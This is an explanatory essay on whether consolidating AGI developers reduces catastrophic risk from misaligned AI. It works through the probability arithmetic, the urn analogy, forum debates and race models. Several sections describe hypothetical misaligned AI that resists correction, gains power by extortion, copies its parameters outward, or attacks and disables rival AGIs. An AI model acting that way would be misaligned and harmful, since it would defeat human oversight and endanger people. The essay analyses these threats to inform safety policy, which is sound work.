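# Does having fewer AGI developers lower the risk from a misaligned system?

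## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Many researchers worry that one of these companies will build a misaligned AGI, which would pursue goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. Developers shape a system's goals indirectly, mostly by rewarding behaviour during training, and a system can earn the rewards while acquiring a goal the developers did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system as able as a human expert in every field, running in thousands of copies, might resist correction and do irreversible damage.

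If every attempt to build AGI carries some risk of producing a misaligned system, ten developers run that risk many times, while a single developer might run it only once. This is the basis of a case for consolidation, which means reducing the number of projects, possibly to one, by merger, closure or agreement. A project is an organisation, or a group under one decision-maker, that trains its own frontier AI systems, meaning systems among the most capable of their time. Firms that build products on somebody else's model do not count, since they are not trying to build AGI themselves.

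Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Each project that tries to build AGI may produce a misaligned system that escapes correction.
2. One such system can be enough for a catastrophe, even if every other system works as its developers intended.
3. The projects' failures are at least partly independent, so that some projects may fail where others would not.
4. Merging or closing projects does not make the remaining project much more likely to fail.
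5. Few efforts to build AGI survive outside the project that remains.

The argument depends heavily on each developer's risk of failure being independent of the others'. If every developer used the same training method, and a hidden flaw in it made every resulting system misaligned, closing all but one of the developers would prevent nothing, because the remaining one would still fail. The remaining developer's own risk of failure matters too. A merged project that is five times as likely to fail as each of the five rivals it replaced is no safer than the five were together. And if a merger drives disgruntled researchers into a secret programme abroad, there is still more than one project.

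### Drawing balls from an urn

The clearest statement of the argument came from a reader on the forum LessWrong, where Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson had posted their research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). The note compared one Western project with several on racing, concentration of power and security against theft. Hadshar and Davidson concluded, with a good deal of hesitation, that centralising was probably bad on balance. The reader replied that they had missed an important argument.

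The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of possible AI systems. Some balls are aligned systems, which pursue the goals their developers intended, and others are misaligned. The proportion is uncertain, but better alignment research can raise the share of aligned ones. Each project makes its own draw, and the commenter held that a misaligned system does more harm than an aligned one does good, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it. If one company drew an aligned system and another drew a misaligned one three months later, the commenter thought the head start would help little. On this view, the right policy is to improve the mix and draw as seldom as possible, because each draw repeats a risk of, say, 5% (an illustrative figure, not an estimate).

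Hadshar and Davidson had already discussed racing, and the commenter agreed that it makes matters worse. Hurried developers cut corners on safety, which worsens the mix, and the fear of losing leads them to draw more often. But the number of draws matters even without a race, since ten careful laboratories that weren't trying to beat one another would still draw ten times.

The commenter wanted a tightly controlled process instead, with close inspection of every ball drawn from the urn. Researchers would use any aligned system for alignment research, and would draw again only when they were confident of not getting a misaligned one. The proposal concerns pace as much as the number of organisations. If a single project trained one dangerous system after another, it would be drawing from the urn just as several rivals would, and merging the rivals would have achieved little.

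The commenter applied similar reasoning to theft. In the example, a hacker has a 50% chance of stealing the trained parameters of a single central project, but only a 33% chance for each of three projects, because the hacker has to divide the effort. If the three attempts are independent, the hacker has about a 70% chance of at least one success. The commenter made these numbers up, and Hadshar and Davidson had pointed out that a central project might provoke more serious attacks than any one company does. The example still bears on the fifth premise, because a thief who can run and retrain a stolen model may become a new project outside everybody's control.

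One disagreement in the exchange was partly about words. The commenter thought that regulation strict enough to work would amount to centralisation, because a central body would decide who may train which models and how. The note's authors replied that they meant a single project doing all the pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage in making a model. In a footnote to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, they define centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Their definition is more useful here because a regulator that supervises five developers may lower the risk of each attempt without reducing the number of developers making attempts.

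The urn analogy comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for those with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagined that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few simple materials. Cities would soon be destroyed, because among billions of people somebody would want to do it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity greatly strengthens policing and global governance.

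The commenter adapted Bostrom's urn so that each ball stands for one particular system. In Bostrom's version, each ball is a technology, which soon becomes available to others once one person has discovered it. Treating the balls as systems makes the number of projects matter. It also raises a new doubt, because two projects that use the same method may in effect draw the same ball twice while each believes its draw is new.

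AI Impacts' *AGI in a vulnerable world* is an earlier application of the idea that stays closer to Bostrom. Its concern is that very large numbers of people might become able to build AGI. Machine-learning researchers have strong norms of openness, which spread knowledge quickly and make it harder for secretive organisations to recruit. If individuals also gained access to far more computing power, and if unsafe AGI were much easier to build than safe AGI, the world could become vulnerable quite suddenly. Merging the leading companies would do little to reduce that danger unless it also slowed the spread of knowledge and hardware.

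### The older idea that many AIs would restrain a bad one

The opposite view predates both applications of the urn to AGI, and it was prominent at the founding of OpenAI. When Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that intended to share its work widely, the journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this might put powerful AI into the wrong hands. Musk answered that the best protection against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group held a decisive advantage. Altman compared the situation to human society, where most people are decent and together can contain the few who are not. He expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way, and thought this much more likely than a future in which one AI was vastly more powerful than everything else.

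The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in the essay *Should AI Be Open?* He imagined two researchers. Dr. Good wants to spend years testing her design before she switches it on, while Dr. Amoral does not care about testing. In a fair race Dr. Amoral wins, because skipping the tests is quicker. The hope had been that the ablest people would understand the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving her an advantage. But if she publishes everything she learns, she loses that advantage, because Dr. Amoral can download her work and run it at once. Openness therefore lets the most careless person with a powerful enough computer set the pace for everyone.

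Alexander granted that openness could prevent a dangerous monopoly if AI systems improved gradually and their makers could control them easily, but he objected that OpenAI's founders were betting on that kind of world. If a system could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, other systems would have no time to contain it, however many there were. Musk and Altman were also talking mainly about bad people using AI. Their answer applies to misaligned systems only if we also assume that the well-behaved systems will be numerous and strong enough, and that people will let them act in time.

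A version of the founders' idea reappeared in the replies to the urn comment. Hadshar answered that more projects also means more attempts at alignment, and that it was not obvious to her that going from one project to two or three was bad on balance. She worried more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about misaligned systems surrounded by powerful aligned ones. Her co-author went further, suggesting that a single responsible laboratory might rescue the rest by finding a method of alignment and sharing it, or by producing experimental evidence of misalignment so strong that every other developer had to change course. The commenter had doubts about the sharing, because a company would be giving valuable intellectual property to its competitors, and had seen little sign of companies competing to be the safest.

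One comparison from that exchange shows that people who agree on the odds of solving alignment can still recommend opposite policies if they disagree about the second premise. Hadshar's co-author said he would expect better odds with five projects of which two had solved alignment than with one project that had a two-in-five chance of solving it. Suppose that a project which has not solved alignment always builds a misaligned system. Then the five projects are certain to produce two good systems and three bad ones, while the single project has a 60% chance of producing a bad one. If one bad system is enough, the five projects guarantee a catastrophe and the single project is the better choice. If two good systems can hold off three bad ones, the five projects are much better.

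Neither side held an extreme version of its position. Hadshar's co-author thought one good project could probably save the others for the next few years, but that this might reverse once AI systems could design weapons capable of ending the world. In a later exchange, he wrote that he had become more worried about races between developers. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six. Someone with that view would reject a single project but still have reason to welcome some consolidation, given how many developers there are.

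### The developers today and Altman's three endgames

The leading developers are three American organisations: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also train large models. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have all released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The number of projects ranges from three to more than eight, depending on how far behind the leaders a developer can be and still count. Merging only the American companies would not reduce the number of Chinese developers, which is why Hadshar and Davidson asked only about the Western projects.

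Consolidation, previously discussed in forum comments, is now discussed in company meetings too. On 19 October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the week before about three proposals for developing AI safely. The first is an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear facilities. This body would enforce safety rules and audit models before their release, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

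Altman called the second proposal the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Long Yue's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* (2026), an account for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, traces it to an idea Hassabis put forward about ten years ago. The main AI companies would in effect merge, or pool what they produce, in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund and run together. The institution would supply new models to the countries taking part. In the third proposal, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan" after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one company would build an AI that can improve itself. It would use the resulting wealth to deprive all the others of computing power or, in the phrase from the meeting, to "melt everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that run AI systems).

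These plans address different parts of the argument. An inspectorate tries to make each attempt safer without changing the number of developers. The CERN-like body reduces the number by consent, while the "Eliezer plan" reduces it by force, and only after the winner has made its own attempt, very probably in the middle of a race. If that attempt produces a misaligned system, shutting down the competitors comes too late to help.

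Altman favoured the inspectorate and said of the third plan, "Obviously I think that one's terrible". According to Long, he added that he had included it only for completeness. His dislike of a single dominant AI goes back to 2015, and an interview published ten days after the report was titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. He told staff that OpenAI would have to decide within a year which path to push for. He acknowledged that both the inspectorate and the merger would need large-scale coordination among companies or governments, and that for now OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors.

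## The basic arithmetic of several attempts

Suppose that n projects each try to build AGI, and that each has the same probability p of failing, which means producing a misaligned system that escapes correction. Each project avoids failure with probability 1 − p. If the projects are independent, so that learning how one of them turned out would tell us nothing about the others, the chance that all of them avoid failure is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

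1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each project has the 5% risk from the urn example, the chance that five projects all avoid failure is 0.95^5, or 0.774, so the chance of at least one failure is 0.226. With ten projects, it is 0.401. The table gives the result for other values of p. Its last column shows how much the risk falls if a single project replaces the five and is no riskier than each of them was. The probabilities in this table and in the worked examples below are illustrative, not estimates.

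| p | 1 project | 2 projects | 5 projects | 10 projects | Fall in risk from 5 projects to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.226 | 0.401 | 0.176 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.672 | 0.893 | 0.472 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.469 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.99999 | over 0.99999 | 0.100 |

When each project's probability of causing a catastrophe, p, is small, the total risk from n projects is close to n times p. At p = 0.01, ten projects carry a risk of 0.096. Adding the ten probabilities gives 0.1, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two projects fail. These cases are rare when p is small, since the chance that any two given projects both fail is p², or one in ten thousand here. At p = 0.2 they are common, and adding the risks of five projects gives 1, or certain catastrophe, when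 the true risk is 0.672.

Biosafety researchers use the same formula for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) estimates the chance that an engineered flu virus escapes by infecting a worker without anyone noticing. US records showed four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Klotz and Sylvester also derived a more pessimistic rate of 2.4% a year from a government risk assessment of a planned facility in Kansas, which raises the chance to 91%.

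They then multiplied the 91% by a 30% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, and got 27%. This counts only one escape, but a 2.4% chance per laboratory-year gives an average of 2.4 escapes over a hundred laboratory-years. If each escape has its own 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the correct figure on their inputs is 1 − (1 − 0.024 × 0.3)^100, or about 51%. The same mistake is easy to make with AGI. To avoid it, we should define p as the probability that a single attempt ends in a misaligned system that nobody can correct, and only then combine the probabilities across projects.

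The result also depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate even from accident records, and AGI developers have no comparable records. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of virus experiments, describes two estimates based on the same infection data. One put the chance of causing a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, who argued that his own precautions made an accident far less likely, estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

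### When fewer projects help most

If n projects merge into one with the same p, the risk falls by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n. To find where this is largest, write q for 1 − p, so that the benefit is q − q^n. Its slope is 1 − nq^(n−1), which is zero when q^(n−1) = 1/n. The benefit therefore peaks at

p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)).

Merging five projects into one reduces the risk most when p ≈ 0.33, where the risk falls by about 0.53, from about 0.87 to 0.33. For two projects, the largest reduction is 0.25, at p = 0.5. For ten, it is about 0.70, at p ≈ 0.23.

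The benefit of having fewer projects shrinks as p moves away from the peak in either direction. If alignment is easy and p is 0.01, five projects pose a total risk of about 5%, so merging them can lower the risk by only about four percentage points, though even that reduction in the risk of human extinction would be worth a great deal. If alignment is very hard and p is 0.9, closing four of the five projects lowers the risk only from near certainty to 0.9, while closing the last one would lower it to zero. With five projects to begin with, closing the last one lowers the risk more than closing the other four whenever p is above about 0.48.

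Someone very pessimistic about alignment therefore has little reason to settle for a single project and more reason to support a halt. The formula leaves out any benefits of AGI, so it ranks zero projects best whatever the value of p. An optimist who expects large benefits can accept a 1% risk from one project and still object to a 5% risk from five.

Published estimates usually give the total risk, from which we can work back to p. The economist Gan (2026) collects several in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The highest is 75%. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, used it in an August 2026 proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, as an example of the risk of AI takeover if development runs at full speed. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave 25% for a takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The figures refer to different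 events and periods, so they are only a rough guide.

If three independent projects are equally risky and their total risk is 75%, each carries a 37% risk, and closing two would cut the total by 38 percentage points. A total of 25% means about 9% each and a cut of 16 points, while a total of 10% means about 3.5% each and a cut of 6.5 points. Over this range, consolidation reduces risk more when the estimated total is higher. With three projects, the reduction starts to shrink only once the total exceeds about 81%, so someone would have to be very pessimistic about alignment to think the risk is too high for merging them to help much.

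### When some projects are riskier than others

Real projects differ in how careful they are. If project i fails with probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager use this rule in the main version of their AI race model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). They multiply together each developer's chance of not causing a disaster to get the chance that nobody causes one.

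If four careful projects each have a 2% risk of failure and a reckless one has a 30% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 35%. Closing the reckless project lowers that to 8%, while closing all four careful ones lowers it only to 30%. About eighteen projects at 2% would together be as risky as the reckless one.

A voluntary merger could easily go wrong in this way, since the companies most willing to join may be those already worried about safety. If the four careful projects merged and the reckless one stayed out, the number of projects would fall from five to two, but the combined risk would fall only from 35% to 31%. Using the average risk per project would hide this problem. The average here is 7.6%, and five projects at 7.6% have a combined risk of 33%, which is slightly below the true 35% and doesn't show that one project accounts for most of the risk.

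Some evidence suggests that developers differ this much in their practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Nobody can convert these grades into values of p, and a poor grade alone isn't enough to decide which project to close. A project's contribution to the risk is the chance that it builds AGI multiplied by the chance that it then fails, so a fairly careful company that builds AGI adds more risk than a careless one that never gets near it.

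### What counts as an attempt

So far n has been the number of companies, which depends on who counts as a frontier developer. The AI Futures Project's example has three, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) referred to roughly five, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number at five to ten in the United States alone. At p = 0.05, three companies give a risk of 14% and ten give 40%, so the definition can almost triple the estimated risk.

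It may also be better to count attempts than companies. An attempt is one occasion when somebody builds a system that is capable of catastrophe and might prove misaligned. Most training runs don't count, because they are small experiments whose products could do little harm. Once models are capable enough, each new generation of a frontier model counts, since further training can give it goals that its predecessor lacked. A company that builds five generations at a 5% risk each runs the same 22.6% risk as five companies that build one each. But if two of three companies run out of money before they reach AGI, there is only one attempt.

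A thousand copies of a model have the same trained parameters, so if one of them has a goal its developers didn't intend, the others very probably have it too. Treating the copies as independent attempts, each with a 0.5% risk, would wrongly give a total risk of more than 99%. A company that doubles the number of copies therefore does not double its attempts, although copies can still behave differently because they face different situations and some may have more opportunity to do harm.

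Counting attempts is awkward when the danger lasts as long as a system is running. Gan's model uses rates instead and splits the danger into two kinds. State hazard comes from keeping a model of a given ability in use, so it grows with every month of use. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, which may behave in ways its developers have never seen, so it grows with each gain in ability. Gan adds the hazards together and converts the total, H, into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is a probability of about 11%. For independent projects this is equivalent to the earlier calculation, but it also shows that a single project can accumulate a good deal of risk by keeping a dangerous model running for years, even without a second attempt.

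The AI Futures Project also proposes a monthly measure, in which outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and the government sets a limit, for example 1% a month. In its example, this lowers the total risk to about 40% with three companies. That roughly matches the arithmetic, since three companies at 1% a month for 18 months give 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. At the same limit over the same period, the total would be 84% with ten companies and 17% with one. A limit for each company therefore controls the total only if the government also controls how many companies there are and how long they continue.

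### The assumptions behind the formula

The simple formula relies on strict versions of the premises listed earlier: failures are fully independent, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk of each attempt doesn't depend on the number of projects, and no new project replaces a closed one. It also assumes that every project makes exactly one attempt, that no project's success or failure prevents the others from making theirs, and that nobody learns from earlier attempts.

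Learning can greatly change the result when attempts come one after another. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* accepts that every AI ever built has to avoid disaster, even if no single project is very risky. But its author expects the risk to fall as people get better at alignment and aligned AGIs help them. If the risk per attempt stays at 5%, the total risk passes 99% after about ninety attempts. If it starts at 5% and halves each time, the total never reaches 10%.

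*Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an advanced AI system is safe, rejects applying 1 − (1 − p)^n to the many AI systems that one developer runs, partly because developers may see failed attempts at catastrophe and react. A developer that caught a system competently trying to copy its trained parameters to an outside machine would probably watch all similar systems more closely. In the guide's more extreme example, the developer withdraws every system until it has re-established that they are safe.

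Suppose that each attempt has a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 15% chance of an alarming but harmless failure, after which everybody stops. Ten attempts then carry a total risk of about 22%, compared with 40% if nobody stopped after a harmless failure, and further attempts can never raise it above 25%. The lower figures assume that every developer learns of the failure and stops. A single project would at least know about its own near misses, whereas rivals might keep theirs secret or carry on regardless.

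Some models of AI races do not treat every project's attempt as a separate source of risk. In an alternative version of their model, Jensen and colleagues assume that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Five projects with a 5% risk each then produce a total risk of 5%, instead of the 22.6% from five independent attempts, and merging them makes no difference unless it changes how careful the winner is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats two racing countries the same way. In its example, the winner has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the risk when both race is 15%, compared with 28% for two independent attempts. In Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has gone beyond what is safe, so the trailing firm adds no danger directly.

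Gan's main model also removes the direct effect of numbers, by assuming that each of N companies carries 1/N of a fixed total hazard. This makes it easier to study how competition changes the companies' behaviour, but it can't show whether an extra company adds danger of its own. Gan therefore tries another version, in which each company adds its own hazard instead of sharing a fixed total. If the companies' speed stays the same and three companies produce a 75% risk, one produces 37% and five produce 90%. When Gan lets the companies choose their speed, the total risk still rises with each company added, from one to five.

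The number of developers can matter even if only the winner is dangerous. *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, points out that a larger group is more likely to include at least one team that always ignores safety, and that such a team would win. If each team has a 10% chance of always ignoring safety, the chance that at least one does is 41% among five teams and 65% among ten.

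If the first developer to build AGI can stop the others, or the others give up, only the first developer's risk counts, because the other attempts never take place. If the others carry on and build their own AGIs a few months later, each one is a further attempt, and its risk has to be combined with the first developer's.

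## Whether one misaligned system is enough

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the risk of catastrophe if any single failure is enough to cause one. If several projects would have to fail, extra projects could lower the risk. Take five projects with p = 0.2 and independent failures. If any failure is fatal, the risk is 0.672. If a majority must fail, because three aligned systems can contain two misaligned ones, the risk is 0.058. If all five must fail, because one aligned system can protect everybody, the risk is 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. A single project carries a risk of 0.2, so adding the other four raises the risk under the first rule and lowers it under the other two. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p, all of them illustrative.

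| p | One project | Five projects, any failure is fatal | Five projects, a majority must fail | Five projects, all must fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.226 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.672 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.990 | 0.683 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | over 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.590 |

The gap widens as more projects join. With nine projects at p = 0.2, the risk is 0.866 if any failure is fatal and 0.020 if a majority must fail. But under the majority rule, extra projects lower the risk only when each is more likely to succeed than to fail. At p = 0.6, five projects are riskier than one even under that rule, so it offers little reassurance to someone who is pessimistic about alignment.

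The outcome of a conflict between aligned and misaligned systems would depend on more than how many are on each side, since some systems will have far more computing power than others, and their owners will allow them to do different things. The most important factor is how much harm a weaker misaligned system can do before stronger aligned ones stop it.

### Why attack might be easier than defence

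The forum commenter who proposed the urn of AI systems thought that a group trying to destroy humanity would beat a group with equal resources trying to protect it. People are easy to kill and can't be restored, while an AI can keep backup copies. People also care intensely about their own lives and their families', so a misaligned system might gain control by threatening a small number of people. The commenter noted that assassins have killed 8% of US presidents in office and that terrorists often succeed in killing. A few attacks account for a large share of the deaths from terrorism, and the commenter inferred from this that much more capable attackers would kill many more people. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons also seemed to favour the attacker, though by an unknown margin.

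The historical examples support a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. Assassins and terrorists have killed individuals and crowds, but none has come close to killing everyone, and the societies they attacked have recovered. The commenter conceded that killing all of humanity with today's technology would be hard, and thought extortion was a more likely route to power. Pandemics are a more worrying example, because a pathogen released in one place can spread by itself, while a vaccine has to be delivered to billions of people.

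Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made a well-known argument on the other side. It rests on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, a name borrowed from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then follow the second player's strategy.

Christiano applied this idea to the competition for long-run influence. Suppose people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide their resources into 99 parts, each equal to the misaligned AI's, and have every part copy whatever it does to gain money, computing power and other flexible forms of influence. On average they would keep 99% of the influence, and they could do better by cooperating to shut the misaligned AI down. They would need to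 solve alignment first, because otherwise they would have no AI they could trust to copy a clever strategy. If people can copy its strategies this way, one misaligned system among many aligned ones would gain long-run influence roughly in proportion to its resources.

Christiano thought the assumption was roughly right, but he listed many ways it could fail. For example, an AI that takes only actions its users can understand can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them. An AI that respects its users' short-term wishes may fall behind one that cares only about the distant future. Some people might also hand their resources to a misaligned system because doing so seemed sensible at the time. The urn commenter found this list more convincing than Christiano's conclusion.

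The assumption that aligned AIs can keep up with a misaligned one by copying its strategies is most plausible for slow competition over wealth and influence, and least plausible for threats and weapons of mass destruction. Aligned AIs that copy a strategy for earning money end up with more money, but copying a plan to release a pathogen protects nobody. A misaligned AI with only 1% of the resources could threaten to kill people if it didn't need them. Aligned AIs with the other 99% would also have the power to kill people, but no use for it.

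### Whether one good project can save the others

One responsible laboratory might make the others safer by sharing an alignment method or strong evidence of misalignment. Hadshar's co-author suggested a third way, which is to develop safety practices that other companies could afford to adopt. The commenter put the chance that each of these, if it happened, would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe at 75% for the method, 30% for the evidence and 20% for the practices.

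Hadshar's co-author thought a company could help even if it kept its method secret. It could use its aligned AGI to study whether other developers' systems were aligned, or win customers by proving that its own system was. The commenter guessed that fewer than 500 people, and possibly nobody, could check such a proof. The co-author answered that everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government AI institute to check it.

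Sharing a method or raising the alarm makes other projects' attempts safer or prevents them, but neither contains a misaligned system that already exists. These steps therefore work only if the careful project succeeds first and the others listen before they finish their own systems.

We can work out how reliable the rescue would have to be. Let R be the probability that, when some projects succeed and others would fail, the successful ones prevent a catastrophe. For five projects at p = 0.2, the chance of such a mixed result is 0.672 and the chance that all five fail is 0.0003, so the total risk is

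0.0003 + 0.672 × (1 − R).

The risk from five projects equals the single project's risk of 0.2 when R is about 0.70. If R is lower, one project is safer. The commenter's 75% for a shared alignment method would put R just above this threshold, but only if somebody were certain to find a method and share it in time. If the chance of that were even, R would be about 0.38 and the risk from five projects would be 0.42.

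The required reliability also depends on how hard alignment is. At p = 0.6, rescue has to work only about 43% of the time to make five projects as safe as one. At p = 0.05, it has to work about 78% of the time, and for very small p the requirement approaches 1 − 1/n, or 80%. So the more optimistic someone is about alignment, the more reliable rescue should have to be before they welcome extra projects, although the risks are then small.

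The co-author's comparison of five projects with one, described earlier, assumes that exactly two of the five succeed. But five independent projects with a 40% chance each could produce anything from no successes to five. The chance of at least one success is 92%, of at least two 66%, and of at least three 32%. Five projects are therefore safer than a single project with the same 40% chance if two aligned systems can hold off three misaligned ones, but riskier if it takes three aligned systems to hold off two.

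A successful rescue might also end with a single project in charge. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post about what happens after somebody builds an aligned AGI, treats further AGIs as still a serious danger. Its author hopes that the first people to control a superhuman AGI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building more, promise to share the benefits so that other governments agree, and use their AGI to enforce the ban. The urn commenter similarly thought that the defences most likely to work, such as destroying advanced computing hardware or controlling who may use it, look a lot like centralisation. On this view, having several projects may raise the chance that one of them can carry out a rescue, but it would do so by stopping the others.

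### The race between attack and defence

Whether a rescuer or a misaligned system could disable its rivals may depend on how long it has before they can protect themselves. Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, built the lag-attack-defence model to work out when one AGI would disable all the others and when several would survive. They assume that every AGI seeks power and that the first one has a reason to attack potential rivals as soon as it can.

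The model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time (TT) runs from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. Attack time (AT) is how long it then needs to plan and carry out an attack, and defence time (DT) is how long a rival needs to prepare a defence. Lag time (LT) is the first AGI's head start over the second.

Counting from the start of its takeoff, the first AGI can attack after TT + AT. The second AGI begins its own takeoff LT later, so its defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, which means that the first AGI prevails when

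AT < LT + DT.

This condition favours the attacker. Because of the lag, a rival that can defend itself exactly as fast as the first AGI can attack will still lose.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3. If these numbers are in days, the second AGI's defence is ready 18 days after the first AGI has finished its takeoff, 12 days before the attack. Because these times are uncertain, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence. The lag plus the defence time minus the attack time then has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of √19, or about 4.4, so the first AGI prevails with a probability of only about 0.003. In another example, the lag averages 60, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. The first AGI then has 57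 days to spare, so it is almost certain to win.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that more AGI projects would shorten the lag between the first AGI and the second by filling in the gaps between levels of ability. Suppose that n developers each reach AGI at a random moment in the same year. The average lag is then 365/(n + 1) days, which is 122 days for two developers, 61 for five and 33 for ten. If an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the first AGI prevails only if the second arrives more than 27 days later. The chance of that is (1 − 27/365)^n, or 86% with two developers, 68% with five and 46% with ten.

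If an attack takes 6 days, a gap of more than 3 days is enough for the first AGI to prevail, and it still does so 92% of the time against nine competitors. If defence takes longer than attack, the first AGI prevails however many competitors there are. Adding developers therefore protects strongly against a slow attack but hardly at all against a quick one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attack will be quicker than defence and that the lag will be longer than the attack. They draw on cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a program has a hundred flaws and each side has time to find one, the defender will almost certainly fix a different flaw from the one the attacker finds. The defender may gain the advantage once it has the resources to find nearly all of them. For someone who expects a lag of months and attacks that take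 days, they give probabilities that put the chance of one AGI prevailing at 92% or more.

In later versions of the model, the AGIs can decide not to attack. An AGI has a reason to hold back if a failed attack would hurt it badly, perhaps because the others would stop trading with it, or if it doesn't know whether it is ahead. Extra rivals make an attack less attractive, because the attacker has to divide its resources and beat all of them. This is a second way more developers could prevent one AGI from dominating, but it works only if AGIs weigh the downsides of attacking much as the model assumes.

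### What the model implies for the total risk

If the first AGI disables all the others, only its own risk counts, but if several survive, the three failure rules apply. With five developers, each at p = 0.2, and an attack that takes 30 days, the first AGI disables the others 68% of the time. The total risk across both outcomes is 0.35 if any failure among surviving AGIs is fatal and 0.15 if a majority must fail, compared with 0.2 for a single project. If an attack takes 6 days, the totals are 0.22 and 0.19, so the number of developers hardly matters.

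That calculation assumes that an aligned AGI would also disable its rivals. Its developers might forbid this, either because it would be an act of war or because they don't trust their own system enough. The restrictions that make an AGI safe to use could also stop it from protecting people against a less restricted one. If only misaligned AGIs attack and any failure is fatal, the risk with five projects goes back up to 0.672.

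The model also doesn't include humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a conflict between AGIs and humans would be more like a conventional war and would need a different model. In their model, a successful defence protects an AGI from attack, but an AGI that secures its own computers doesn't protect people from a pandemic. A short lag may therefore be enough to protect an aligned AGI but not its users.

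### A tenth of many or a one-in-ten chance

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also ask whether humanity would be better off with one surviving superintelligence or many. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. Humanity could end up with either one superintelligence that has defeated all the others, which has a 10% chance of being aligned, or a large population of superintelligences, about 10% of which are aligned. They think the population would probably be safer, because humanity would almost certainly have some allies and might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

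This argument works only if humanity can survive with about a tenth of the systems aligned. With 100 equally powerful systems, the number of aligned ones will probably be close to ten. That makes the outcome much more predictable than with a single system, but it could be predictably bad. If humanity needs at least five aligned systems to survive, the chance of having them is about 98%. If it needs 20, the chance is about 0.2%, much worse than the 10% chance with a single superintelligence.

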